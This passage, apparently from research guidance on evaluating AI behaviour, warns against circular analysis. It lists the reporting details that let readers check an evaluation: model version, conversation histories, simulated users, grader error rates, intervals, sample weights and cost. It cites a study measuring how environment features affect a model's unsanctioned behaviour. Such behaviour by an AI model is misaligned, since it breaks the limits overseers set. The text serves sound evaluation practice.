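Many of the errors in this kind of research come from picking a history, an edit or a grader because of its results and then measuring the effect on the same results. Statisticians call this circular analysis. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, in *Propensity Inference*, took explicit measures against it when they tested how 12 features of a model's environment affect unsanctioned behaviour. Readers can check for it only if a report gives enough detail:

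- the model's exact version, the interface, the dates, the temperature and the standing instructions
- where the histories came from, how the researcher chose and weighted them, and who wrote the assistant's turns
- which model or person played the user, with what instructions, and whether later messages were replayed or new
- the number of histories, the branches from each and the turns at which they start
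- the statistic, and whether the researcher chose it before seeing any results
- every attempt in a search, including abandoned branches, and the rule for stopping
- the grader's instructions, and its error rates on human-labelled replies, both flagged and unflagged
- the interval, the unit that the researcher resampled to get it, and the between-history variance
- for a zero count, the number of histories as well as the number of replies
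- for a weighted sample, how the researcher calculated the weights, the largest weight and the effective sample size
- the total tokens or cost, including the simulated user and the grader
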